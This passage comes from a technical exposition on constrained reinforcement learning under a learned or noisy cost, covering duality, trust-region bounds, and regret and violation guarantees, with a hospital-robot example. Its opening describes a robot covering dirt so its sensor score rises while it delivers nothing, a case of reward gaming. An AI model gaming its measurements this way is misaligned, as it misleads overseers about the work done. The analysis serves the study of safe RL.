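Osei checked this on one run of each agent. The second agent's figures fit, since 3 = 2 + 1. The first agent's figures are 2 = 0 + 2, but the sensor starts at 20 and the final score is 23, which implies a gain of 3. This discrepancy weakens the empirical check but does not affect the proof.

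If the system enforces a hard cap, so that the cost in an episode can never exceed K, then the true reward is at least the gain in sensor score minus K. This holds in every episode with certainty. A fixed penalty provides no such guarantee, because it discourages the cost without capping it, and Osei's experiments used only the penalty. The guarantee also needs an exact count of the cost, which a simulator can supply. Replace that count with a camera that misses m of the cover actions, and the identity becomes

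gain in sensor score = true reward + measured cost + m.

The lower bound on the true reward drops by m. For example, with four units of dirt and four missed cover actions, the sensor score rises by 4 and the measured cost is 0, but the robot delivers nothing.

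## Duality and policy-update bounds under a learned cost

Osei's penalty on cost stayed fixed throughout training. Primal-dual methods instead raise the penalty while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lower it when the policy is below the limit. Duality theory explains why this finds the best feasible policy. Nearly all of that theory also applies to a learned cost, but "feasible" then means that the policy meets the limit under the learned cost ĉ.

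### The primal-dual loop

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the weight on cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. Call the maximum D(λ). A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so its L is at least its reward, and D(λ) is therefore at least the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. D is convex in λ, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ, so a simple downhill search works. It repeats three steps:

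1. Train a policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and measure its total cost J_c(π).
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

With a learned cost, ĉ replaces c in all three.

The multiplier can lag behind the policy. When Achiam and colleagues ran this loop on their simulated ant, the cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350. The ant then learned to run, and the cost spiked before the multiplier caught up. In the simpler point-robot tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

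Even in a tiny problem, the loop may never settle on one policy. In the earlier choice between a shortcut (reward 1, cost 1) and a detour (reward 0, cost 0), suppose the cost limit is 0.3. When λ is below 1, the best response is the shortcut, and λ rises by 0.7η. When λ is above 1, the best response is the detour, and λ falls by 0.3η. Over many iterations the loop picks the shortcut 30% of the time, so the average cost equals the limit, but each policy has a cost of either 0 or 1.

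Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that most primal-dual guarantees cover only this kind of mixture. To use it, engineers must store every policy from training and pick one at random, and the one they pick may break the limit badly. Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation), which gives each λ a unique best policy. In the shortcut example, a bonus of weight τ makes the policy take the shortcut 30% of the time when λ = 1 + 0.85τ. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations to bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and of the limits, so a tenfold smaller error takes about 3,000 times as many. The guarantee therefore applies to a policy that someone would deploy, but it does not address errors in the cost.

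### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the amount by which the lowest value of D(λ) exceeds the best feasible reward. Paternain and colleagues prove that this gap is zero, although the problem is not convex in the policy itself.

Let P(x) be the best reward under a cost limit of x. Take two limits, x₁ and x₂, and the best policy for each. Visit distributions form a convex set, so some policy has a visit distribution halfway between theirs. Reward and cost are linear in visits, so this policy earns the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits. P at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of P(x₁) and P(x₂). The same argument works for any other weighting, so P is concave, meaning that each further unit of allowed cost adds no more reward than the one before.

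A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d. If that line has slope λ*, then for every x,

P(x) ≤ P(d) + λ*(x − d).

Positive slack guarantees a line with finite slope, because the curve then extends to the left of d. Any policy π earns at most P(J_c(π)), so

J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − d) ≤ P(d).

The left side is L(π, λ*), so its maximum over policies, D(λ*), is at most P(d). D(λ*) also cannot be lower than P(d), so the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues get this last step from a general theorem of convex analysis, but the geometry is the same.

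The slope λ* is the reward gained per unit of relaxed limit, and slack bounds it from above. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1, total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Setting x = d − ζ, where ζ is the slack, gives 0 ≤ P(d) − λ*ζ, so λ* ≤ 1/(ζ(1 − γ)).

### The same theorem with ĉ in it

The strong duality proof requires only that the cost be bounded and that some policy keep its expected cost strictly below the limit d. A learned cost ĉ is bounded if it is a classifier's output between 0 and 1, and using it doesn't change the set of visit distributions, which depends only on the environment. So if some policy has J_ĉ(π) < d, the proof applies unchanged, and the optimal value of the dual problem equals the highest reward among policies with J_ĉ(π) ≤ d.

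The averaging step above is not available when the transition model may be wrong, because the same policy has a different visit distribution in each possible environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) deals with this case, where the constraints must hold across a range of environments.

Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a gridworld with a short route to the goal over an unsafe bridge and a longer route over a safe one. The agent had to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With exact maximisation in the first step, the duality gap effectively vanished and the agent took the longer route. If a classifier marked the unsafe bridge as safe, the gap would still effectively vanish, but the agent would cross the unsafe bridge.

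The shortcut example shows how the solution changes as the shortcut's learned cost varies. Its true cost stays at 1, and the limit stays at 0.3.

| Learned cost of the shortcut | Share of shortcuts in the solution | Learned total | True total | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.31 | 97% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
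| 0.29 | 100% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 |

Whenever the limit d binds, the loop settles on a new policy whose total cost under the learned model equals d. Its true total cost therefore differs from d by the model's total error for that policy.

The multiplier measures how much reward the policy would gain per unit if the limit on the learned cost were loosened slightly, and it is a poor guide to the same quantity for the true cost. As the classifier misses more, the multiplier first rises, because each unit of measured cost corresponds to more real cost and so allows more reward. It then drops to zero, because even the worst policy satisfies the learned constraint. The row of the table with λ = 0 is the most dangerous, though an engineer could misread it as showing that the constraint is easy to satisfy.

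A uniform error affects the multiplier differently. If the hospital robot's classifier reads 0.01 too low at each of 200 steps, a limit of two bumps is equivalent to a limit of four. The multiplier is the slope of the true curve at four, which is no higher than the slope at two because the curve is concave. Underestimating cost can therefore raise or lower the multiplier.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) analyses a primal-dual method whose value estimates are inexact. Its bound on the violation after K iterations has one term that shrinks like 1/√K and another, 2f/(U − λ*), that more iterations do not reduce. Here f measures the error in the value estimates. U is a cap on the multiplier and must be above λ*.

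### Policies that a network can represent

The zero-gap proof allows every possible policy, including the one whose visits lie halfway between two others. A neural network of fixed size may not represent that policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues call a policy class ε-universal if, for any policy, the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. They prove that the dual problem then loses at most

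(B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε / (1 − γ)

of the best reward. B_r and B_c are the largest step reward and step cost, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a limit lowered by B_c ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1, ε = 0.001 and a multiplier of 5, the loss is at most 0.6, out of a possible total of 100.

With a learned cost, λ_ε becomes the multiplier on the learned constraint. If no policy meets even the slightly lowered limit under ĉ, the multiplier is infinite and the bound gives no information. Both the bound and the convergence theorem concern the value of the dual problem. Under the theorem, the loop's dual value gets close to the best reward, up to errors from the step size, the policy class and imperfect training in the first step. Neither result bounds the true cost of the policy from a particular iteration.

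Theorems about the final policy differ widely in how small the policy class's error must be. For a target error of ε, Lu and colleagues need the class's error to be at most ε⁴, up to constants, while the earlier results they list need between ε⁶ and ε¹⁶. If ε is 0.1, and ignoring constants, the limit is 10⁻⁴ for Lu and colleagues and between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁶ for the earlier results.

### Slack that appears and disappears

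Positive slack is the only condition in the duality theorem that a learned cost can easily break, and it can do so in both directions. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, work out the conversion in a related setting. Their agent cannot see the full state, and it acts on a window of its recent observations and actions. Treating that window as the state gives a simplified problem in which each policy's total cost is off by at most some amount b. They prove three things that also hold for a learned cost whose totals are within b of the true ones for every policy:

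- If the true slack is ζ and the limit stays the same, the slack in the simplified problem is at least ζ − b. When b exceeds ζ, there may be none.
- A policy that is feasible in the simplified problem can exceed the true limit by up to b.
- Lowering the limit by b removes that excess, at a price in reward, and the slack must then be more than 2b for their bounds to apply.

The hospital robot's safest policy averages half a bump per shift. If the classifier overestimates the cost by 0.01 at each step, that policy appears to average 2.5 bumps, no policy is feasible under ĉ, and the multiplier grows by at least 0.5η per iteration for as long as training runs. This failure is easy to notice, but engineers cannot tell from the growing multiplier whether the task is impossible or the classifier is wrong.

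In a more crowded ward, even the safest policy might average three bumps, so that no policy meets the limit. If the classifier's output is 0.01 too low, that policy appears to average one, which leaves a full bump of slack under ĉ. Every condition of the theorem then holds, and the loop can converge to a policy that actually averages four bumps without anything in the log looking wrong.

A smaller error can still cause problems by raising the multiplier that the learned problem needs. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the true slack ζ is 1.5. A common cap on the multiplier, 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), is then about 133. If learned cost totals can be off by 1, the slack under ĉ may be only 0.5, and the learned problem could need a multiplier as high as 200. The multiplier would then hit its cap, and the loop might not satisfy even the learned limit.

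Zaccaria and colleagues can make b as small as they like by lengthening the window of observations, but a learned cost has no comparable parameter to adjust. Their b is 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)², where l is the length of the window and κ measures how quickly old observations stop mattering. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a window of 20 steps reduces b to about 0.02.

### The bound for each policy update

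Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al.) computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the previous update. The idealised update picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to an estimated cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most δ from the current policy. The policies within δ form the trust region. The reward and cost estimates both use states that the current policy visited, since the new policy has not run yet.

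The proof bounds the error from using those old states. It relies on the cost advantage, which is the extra total cost of taking an action once and then following the current policy, instead of following that policy throughout.

1. The change in total cost from one policy to the next equals the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the new policy's states, divided by 1 − γ. This is exact.
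2. Replacing the new states with the old ones introduces an error. It is at most 2α/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two state distributions, where α is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, in any state. The distance is total variation, which runs from 0 to 1.
3. That distance is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities.
4. The average distance between action probabilities is at most √(δ/2), by Pinsker's inequality.

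Multiplying these together gives their Proposition 2:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ α / (1 − γ)².

Take γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1. Then √(2δ) is 0.141, and

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 140.

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The theorem permits an excess larger than this maximum, so it doesn't usefully limit the cost even without label noise. These settings are realistic. The original experiments used the same KL step and cost limits between 0.1 and 10, but with γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted excess to about 563. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 with γ = 0.99 and the same α would require a KL step about 20,000 times smaller.

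With a learned cost, the proposition holds for ĉ, and the cost-error identity adds one more term:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ α̂ / (1 − γ)² + E[c − ĉ] / (1 − γ).

Here α̂ is the largest expected advantage under the learned cost, and the last average is over the new policy's visits. This last term probably matters more in practice than the 140, even though an average error of 0.01 per step adds only 1. The 140 is a worst case, and the experiments stayed far from it, since the method held the cost close to the limit in every task. After each update the algorithm also runs the new policy, measures the excess and corrects it, but it measures with ĉ, so the measurement does not capture the last term.

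The trust region does not keep the last term small either. It is centered on the latest policy and moves with each update, while the cost model's training data stay fixed. Even for a single update, with the numbers above, steps 3 and 4 only limit the shift in the state distribution to 99 × 0.071 ≈ 7, and the shift can never exceed 1 anyway. The theorem therefore does not rule out a single update that sends the robot into the dim corridor permanently.

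In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues added a bonus to the true cost, equal or proportional to a network's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. The bonus is never negative, so even with a bad estimate, the total they constrained was at least the true cost, though a bad estimate could still reduce reward. In their comparison, the bonus almost entirely offset the violations caused by the method's own approximations. A learned model that replaces the true cost doesn't give this protection, because it can underestimate that cost.

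### A bound on bad episodes

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend the method from average cost to bad episodes. They want the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit ℓ to be at most some p. Cantelli's inequality bounds that probability for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is enough that

μ + σ √(1/p − 1) ≤ ℓ.

For p = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must lie seven standard deviations below the limit.

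They prove a worst-case bound on the constraint violation for each update, with the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² as before. They state that their bounds, like the original ones, leave out the error from estimating costs and advantages from sampled runs, and that the bounds loosen as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, which the bound does not cover.

The support for the method is therefore experimental, and it is good. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three simulated tasks, with 30 random seeds each and p = 0.02. Over the second half of training, the new method exceeded the limit in an average of 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of episodes. The original method, given a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit, averaged 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. The new method's lower rates came with a drop in reward of 60% and 67% in the first two tasks and 30% in the third.

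The wide margin gives some protection against modest errors in μ and σ, but missed violations can still let an unsafe policy pass because they lower both estimates. Suppose the limit is 10 bumps per shift, and the robot has 20 bumps in 5% of shifts, all in the dim corridor, and none in the other shifts. The true probability of a bad shift is 5%, well over the permitted 2%. If the classifier misses all of those bumps, the measured mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the policy passes with the largest possible margin.

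### Underestimated cost values

The bounds so far assume an exact total for whatever cost the algorithm uses. In deep reinforcement learning, a second network usually estimates that total, and its estimates tend to be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* traces this to minimisation. When a policy exceeds the cost limit, the update favours actions with low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only by chance.

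Suppose that two actions both lead to a true future cost of 10, and that each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 9.9 three times out of four and 10.1 otherwise, so its average is 9.95. The minimum is therefore biased low by 0.05, even though each estimate is unbiased. Each state's estimate builds on the estimate for the next state, so if the same shortfall recurs at every later step, it can grow to 0.05 × 0.99/0.01 ≈ 5 with a discount factor of 0.99.

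To check whether this happens in practice, the experimenters compared estimated cost values with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested Constrained Policy Optimization and a primal-dual method whose multiplier also responds to how fast the cost is changing. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost during training in various environments. The simulator's costs had no noise, so the value network caused the whole gap.

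MICE addresses this underestimation by keeping a memory of unsafe states and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight on this extra cost rises when the value network underestimates cost and falls when it overestimates. In tests on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25, MICE had fewer violations than the standard methods and similar or better reward. Adding a fixed amount to the cost estimate did not work as well. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so the benefit seems to come from which states receive the extra cost. Taking the higher estimate from two separately trained value networks reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

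The theory is weaker than the experiments. The paper's bound is the Proposition 2 bound minus I, the expected total of the extra cost. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and a KL step of 0.01, as in the worked example. If α is again 0.1, the bound is 25 + 140 − I, which is below the trivial maximum of 100 only if I exceeds 65. The paper also proves that the value estimates converge to the correct values, but the proof requires the extra cost to shrink to zero, and the improvement in the bound shrinks with it.

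A learned cost leaves two gaps, one between the value network's estimate and the total of ĉ, and another between the totals of ĉ and c. MICE narrows the first by checking estimates against costs summed along real episodes. If those costs come from a classifier, the check pulls the estimates towards J_ĉ. The memory has the same limitation, because it stores states with a positive cost, and a missed violation has a learned cost of zero. The paper acknowledges that real costs may be noisy and suggests storing states by their expected future cost instead, which would smooth out isolated errors. A state in the dim corridor would still stay out of the memory if the classifier also missed every violation that followed.

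## Learning costs from noisy measurements, and what bias does to the bounds

An agent can learn an unknown cost function from noisy readings and still keep every policy within the limit from the first episode. The proofs assume that the agent starts with a safe policy and that the readings are correct on average. A learned cost usually fails the second assumption, and the resulting constraint violation can grow in proportion to the length of training.

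### Regret and cumulative violation

Regret is the total reward an agent loses over K episodes by not following the best feasible policy, π*, from the start:

regret = Σ_k ( J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k) )

Cumulative violation here means the total without cancellation, unless stated otherwise. Episodes have H steps, and neither J_r nor J_c has a discount.

A useful theorem bounds both total regret and total constraint violation, because neither means much alone. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than π*, which makes its regret negative, and a robot that never moves may have no violation but high regret.

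### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Liu and colleagues call their zero-violation algorithm OptPess-LP, because it combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of cost and finds its policy by linear programming (LP). Suppose the hospital robot works 50-step shifts, moves among S = 20 places and has A = 4 possible actions. The limit d is two bumps per shift, and the robot starts with a safe policy π₀ that averages c₀ = 0.5. Before each shift, the algorithm does the following:

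1. Count how often the robot has taken each action in each place, separately for each step of the shift. Call the count N.
2. Average the readings behind each count. This gives an average cost c̄, an average reward r̄ and an estimated probability for each next place.
3. Compute a confidence width u = √(Z/N), where Z is the logarithm of 16S²AHK/δ. For 10,000 shifts and δ = 0.05, Z is about 26, so u is 0.51 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 10,000.
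4. Raise the cost estimate to c̄ + (1 + HS)u, and raise the reward estimate by a larger multiple of u.
5. Add up the raised costs for π₀. If the total is at least halfway between c₀ and d, which is 1.25 here, run π₀ for this shift.
6. Otherwise, find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d, and run that policy.

An action that the robot has rarely tried therefore appears to have both a high reward and a high cost. The raised reward makes the robot more likely to try it, while the raised cost limits how often. In practice, the robot starts with policies close to π₀ and moves further away as the widths shrink.

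The safety proof assumes that every average lies within its width of the true value. The raised cost then exceeds the true cost by at least HSu at each step, which is enough to cover errors in the estimated transitions. Each of the S next-state probabilities is off by at most u, and the cost still to come is at most H, so these errors can make the estimated total too low by at most HSu per step. The true total is therefore at most the raised total, which is at most d.

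The reward estimate needs a larger increase because the pessimistic check may exclude π*. Some mixture of π* and π₀ always passes the check. The reward multiple, (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/(d − c₀)), is large enough that this mixture's estimated reward is at least the true reward of π*, so the pessimistic check does not stop the algorithm from exploring.

The theorem shows that safe learning is possible, but its constants make these widths too large to use as they stand. After 10,000 shifts, no count can exceed 10,000, so the algorithm still adds at least 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 to the cost of every step, when the true cost of a step cannot exceed 1. The robot would still be following π₀, and by the same arithmetic it could not leave π₀ until it had worked more than 60 billion shifts.

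### The rates, and what the agent must know

With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation and regret of order

(H³/ζ₀) √(S³AK),

ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with K. Here ζ₀ = d − c₀ is the slack of the known safe policy. A later algorithm, DOPE, reduced S³ to S². Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, then reduced H³ to H^2.5 with DOPE+, which also has zero violation. For the robot, the two improvements together shrink the regret bound by a factor of about 32, before constants.

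The gain comes from a tighter allowance for errors in the transitions. DOPE's analysis allowed for a future cost as large as H after every step. Yu and colleagues instead bounded how much the estimates of future cost vary over a whole episode, which replaced a factor of 2H in the main term with 8√H. For a 50-step shift, this reduces the factor from 100 to 57, but below 16 steps there is no improvement. Even without constraints, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of H^1.5 √(SAK). DOPE+'s bound is within a factor of √S of this limit when ζ₀ is a fixed fraction of H. Its constants are even larger than those of OptPess-LP, because the added cost includes a term of at least 10,000 H²S²/N per step.

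For agents with several competing rewards, Li and colleagues reach zero violation in a different way. Their method first picks a candidate policy using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, then computes a pessimistic total for the candidate. If that total is above the limit, the agent draws at random between the candidate and the safe policy at the start of the episode. For a candidate with a pessimistic total of 4 bumps, the robot picks the safe policy with probability

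(4 − 2) / (4 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57,

which makes the average 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 4 ≈ 2. "Zero violation" here includes the random draw in the average. On the 43% of such shifts when the robot follows the candidate, its expected cost may be twice the limit.

The method returns a single policy whose shortfall from the best feasible one shrinks like 1/√K, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes. Small slack worsens this guarantee more than it worsens the regret bounds above, because the shortfall contains a factor of (H/ζ₀)² for limits on total cost.

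Li and colleagues also weaken what the agent must know. If it has a safe policy but not that policy's cost, it runs the policy repeatedly until the measured average is clearly below the limit, then uses an upper estimate of the cost. With one constraint, this takes at most about

8H² ln(4K/δ) / ζ₀²

episodes. For the robot, with a slack of 1.5 and a million shifts planned, that is about 160,000 shifts. If the slack were 25, it would be fewer than 600. The agent violates nothing in the meantime, since it is running a safe policy.

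An agent that knows only that some safe policy exists has to find one. Li and colleagues search with two opposing learning algorithms, one that picks policies to reduce violation and one that puts weight on the constraints those policies violate most. This search can violate the limit, but its length does not grow with K, so cumulative violation stays below a constant. Liu and colleagues also reach a constant bound, using a primal-dual method that lowers the limit by an amount shrinking roughly like 1/√k at episode k. Their bound depends on cancellation, because the undershoot in later episodes offsets the excess in earlier ones.

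The need for a known safe policy extends beyond these proofs. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier result that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can have both zero violation and regret that grows more slowly than K, even when an episode is a single choice. They also prove that if violation grows more slowly than √K, the regret bound must depend on the slack. Their algorithms allow the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs keep the same distribution.

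| Result | What the agent knows at the start | Cumulative violation | Lost reward, ignoring logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost, or an upper bound on that cost below the limit | Zero | Regret of order (H³/ζ₀) √(S³AK) |
| Liu and colleagues, primal-dual | The cost of some safe policy, but not the policy | Constant, with cancellation | Regret of order (H³/ζ₀) √(S³AK) |
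| Yu and colleagues, DOPE+ | A safe policy and its cost | Zero | Regret of order (H^2.5/ζ₀) √(S²AK) |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025, changing rewards | A safe policy and its cost | Zero | Regret that grows more slowly than K |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025, changing rewards | That a safe policy exists | Constant | Regret that grows more slowly than K |
| Li and colleagues, main method | A safe policy and its cost | Zero | Shortfall of order 1/√K |
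| Li and colleagues, first extension | A safe policy, but not its cost | Zero | Shortfall of order 1/√K |
| Li and colleagues, second extension | That a safe policy exists | Constant | Shortfall of order 1/√K |

### Where the proof uses zero-mean noise

The safety argument began by supposing that every average lies within its width of the true value. Liu and colleagues justify this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random readings strays from its mean. They assume that the noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier episodes, and that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of fixed size. The inequality then gives

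P( c̄ − c ≥ u ) ≤ exp(−Nu²) = exp(−Z),

and the same bound for errors in the other direction. Z is large enough that the probabilities of all such failures, over every place, action, step and count, add up to at most δ.

This is the only step where the proof connects the cost readings to the true cost. If the readings come from a learned model, their expected value is ĉ, so the inequality places c̄ within u of ĉ. The rest of the proof holds with ĉ in place of c. The algorithm still has zero violation and low regret, but both are measured using the learned cost. Yu and colleagues use the same inequality at the same point, and Li and colleagues directly assume that the expected reading equals the true cost. The transition estimates aren't affected, because the robot sees where it actually ends up.

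The widths also become misleading. They shrink as N, the number of visits in the current run, grows, which is justified only if each visit supplies a new, independent reading. A classifier with fixed weights cannot supply one. After 10,000 visits, the width has shrunk by a factor of 100, although the last 9,999 answers added no information about the true cost.

### A bias of 0.02 per step

Suppose the robot's readings are too low by 0.02 at every step. Over 50 steps, they miss one bump per shift. A policy that averages exactly two bumps by the readings truly averages three, and 10,000 such shifts add up to

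0.02 × 50 × 10,000 = 10,000

bumps over the limit. A violation that grew like √K would be of order 100 before constants. After a million shifts, the hidden violation would be a million and the square-root figure 1,000. More training widens the gap because the bias costs the same amount on every shift.

More data can make the robot less safe. Early on, the raised cost estimates leave a wide margin that can also cover the bias. As the counts grow, the margin shrinks and the algorithm allows policies closer to the learned limit, so the true cost of the policies it selects can rise from below two bumps to nearly three. The total of 10,000 applies to an algorithm with practical widths that has already settled at the learned limit, because with the theoretical constants the robot would still be following π₀ after 10,000 shifts.

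The same error can affect the fallback policy, π₀. A policy that truly averages 2.4 bumps appears to average 1.4. If engineers chose π₀ using these readings, the robot breaks the limit from its first shift. Running π₀ for longer makes the estimate of its cost more precise but leaves the bias in place. The agent would treat an unsafe policy as safe, and every condition it could check would be satisfied.

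Other persistent errors behave like a uniform bias, though a uniform bias is easier to calculate with. A yes-or-no classifier that always mislabels the same situation has a fixed bias there, and so do human judges who share a blind spot. The loss per shift then depends on how often the policy enters those situations.

If an engineer knew that the bias was at most 0.02, they could restore the proof by adding 0.02 to each width, since c̄ would again lie within its width of c. Algorithms for constraints that change over time make a similar adjustment, but they adjust for an error whose total over training is bounded.

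### Corruption budgets

In Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, rewards and costs are random, and their distributions can change from one episode to the next. The corruption C measures how far their means depart from a single fixed function over all of training. For one constraint, with mean cost g_k in episode k, it is

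C = min over fixed g of Σ_k Σ_{s,a} | g_k(s, a) − g(s, a) |.

With several constraints, the sum uses whichever constraint departs furthest in each episode. The paper computes the same sum for rewards and takes the larger of the two totals.

Suppose building work raises the mean cost of five state-action pairs by 0.4 each during 100 of the robot's 10,000 shifts. The best-fitting fixed function is the cost on normal shifts, so C = 100 × 5 × 0.4 = 200. If the work lasted half of all shifts, C would be 10,000. The measure therefore suits short disturbances better than lasting changes.

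If the learner knows C, it can widen its confidence intervals. The width for each state and action becomes

(the usual width) + C/N + C/K.

The middle term is there because disturbances that total C can shift an average of N readings by at most C/N. The last term covers the difference between the fixed function and the average cost over the whole run. With these widths, regret and violation are both of order √K + C, up to logarithms and factors of the problem's size. Those factors matter because the bounds multiply C by the number of states, the number of actions and ln K. The algorithm subtracts the widths from the costs, so it is optimistic about safety as well as reward and does not guarantee zero violation.

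If the guess for C is too high, the algorithm subtracts too much and accepts policies that cost more, so the violation bound grows to √K plus the guess. If the guess is too low, the violation bound still holds, but the best feasible policy may fall outside the set the algorithm considers, and the regret guarantee is lost. For an algorithm that instead adds its widths to the cost, a guess that is too low can break safety, while one that is too high reduces reward.

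When C is unknown, the 2024 method of Stradi and colleagues runs several copies of the algorithm, which use 2, 4, 8 and so on as guesses for C. For 10,000 episodes it needs 14 copies. In each episode, a supervising algorithm picks one copy according to the reward it has earned, minus a penalty for estimated violation. If the penalty is too small, the supervisor will tend to pick copies whose high guesses let them break the limit for more reward. Stradi and colleagues prove that a penalty weight of H divided by the slack is enough to prevent unsafe policies from scoring higher than the best feasible one. With the right weight, the combined method's bounds remain of order √K + C, but setting that weight requires the slack or a lower bound on it.

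*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) avoids the copies in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, where each episode is a single choice. It counts only changes in the constraints as corruption, so the rewards may change freely. If the learner sees the cost of every option after each choice, both totals are of order √K + C even when C is unknown, except that C is divided by the slack in the bound on regret.

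If the learner sees only the cost of the option it chose, violation remains of order √K + C, but regret rises to order √K + C√K. With C = 10 and K = 10,000 rounds, the second term in the regret goes from 10 to 1,000. Regret rises because corrupted readings may rule out a good option, and the learner gets no new readings for an option it avoids. The algorithm therefore has to try every option about √K times at the start. Stradi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that some extra regret is unavoidable here.

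### A fixed bias as corruption

By the definition above, a fixed bias produces no corruption. If the readings have the same mean ĉ in every episode, the best-fitting fixed function is ĉ, and C = 0. The bounds then limit violation to order √K, but only as measured against ĉ, the mean of the readings. In these papers, that mean is the true cost, and it changes because the environment changes.

For a learned cost, corruption has to be measured from c:

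C_true = Σ_k Σ_{s,a} | ĉ_k(s, a) − c(s, a) |,

where ĉ_k is the learned cost in episode k. The argument for the C/N term works for any fixed reference function, so using c as the reference gives a bound on true violation in terms of C_true. With a fixed bias of 0.02, each of the 50 steps contributes at least 0.02, so C_true grows by at least 1 per shift and reaches at least 10,000 after 10,000 shifts. A bound of order √K + C_true is then at least proportional to K, as the direct calculation was. The bound is also loose, because the sum includes states and actions that the robot rarely or never visits.

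This version of the measure shows how fast a cost model would have to improve. Suppose engineers collect true labels during training and keep correcting the classifier so that it misses 1/√k bumps on shift k. Over 10,000 shifts, the missed bumps add up to about 200, which is of order √K. If they instead corrected the whole bias once, after 100 shifts, the total would be 100. True violation can therefore still grow at a square-root rate under a biased cost model if the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, which requires continuing to collect information about c.

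### When constraints are chosen adversarially

Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an adversary can choose the constraints, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than K. Their comparison policy has to meet the limit only on average over the whole run, so the learner cannot tell early on which policies will count as feasible.

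A small example with a cost limit of 0.5 shows the conflict. In the first half of K episodes, a shortcut has reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour has reward 0 and cost 0. In the second half, both options have reward 0, and their cost is 0 in world A and 0.5 in world B.

In world A, the shortcut's average cost over the whole run is 0.5, so always taking it is feasible and earns K/2. If the learner takes the detour in a share p of the first half, its regret is pK/2. It cannot distinguish the worlds during the first half, so it behaves the same way in world B, where its total violation is K/4 − pK/2, even with cancellation. The regret in A and the violation in B add up to K/4 for any p up to one half. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner must accept 2,500 units of regret in A, 2,500 units of violation in B, or a split between the two. This does not contradict the bounds of order √K + C, because C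 is K/2 in both worlds.

What remains possible is a fraction of the best reward. Let ρ be the slack of a strategy that meets the constraints in every round, on a scale where the excess over the limit runs from −1 to 1. Stradi and colleagues explain that earlier algorithms achieve about ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, while violation with cancellation grows more slowly than K. The fraction comes from mixing the best strategy with the safe one. With a share of ρ/(1 + ρ) on the best strategy, the excess in any round is at most

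1 × ρ/(1 + ρ) − ρ × 1/(1 + ρ) = 0.

With ρ = 0.25, the guarantee is a fifth of the best reward, and even the largest possible slack guarantees only half.

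## Safety at every step from yes-or-no labels

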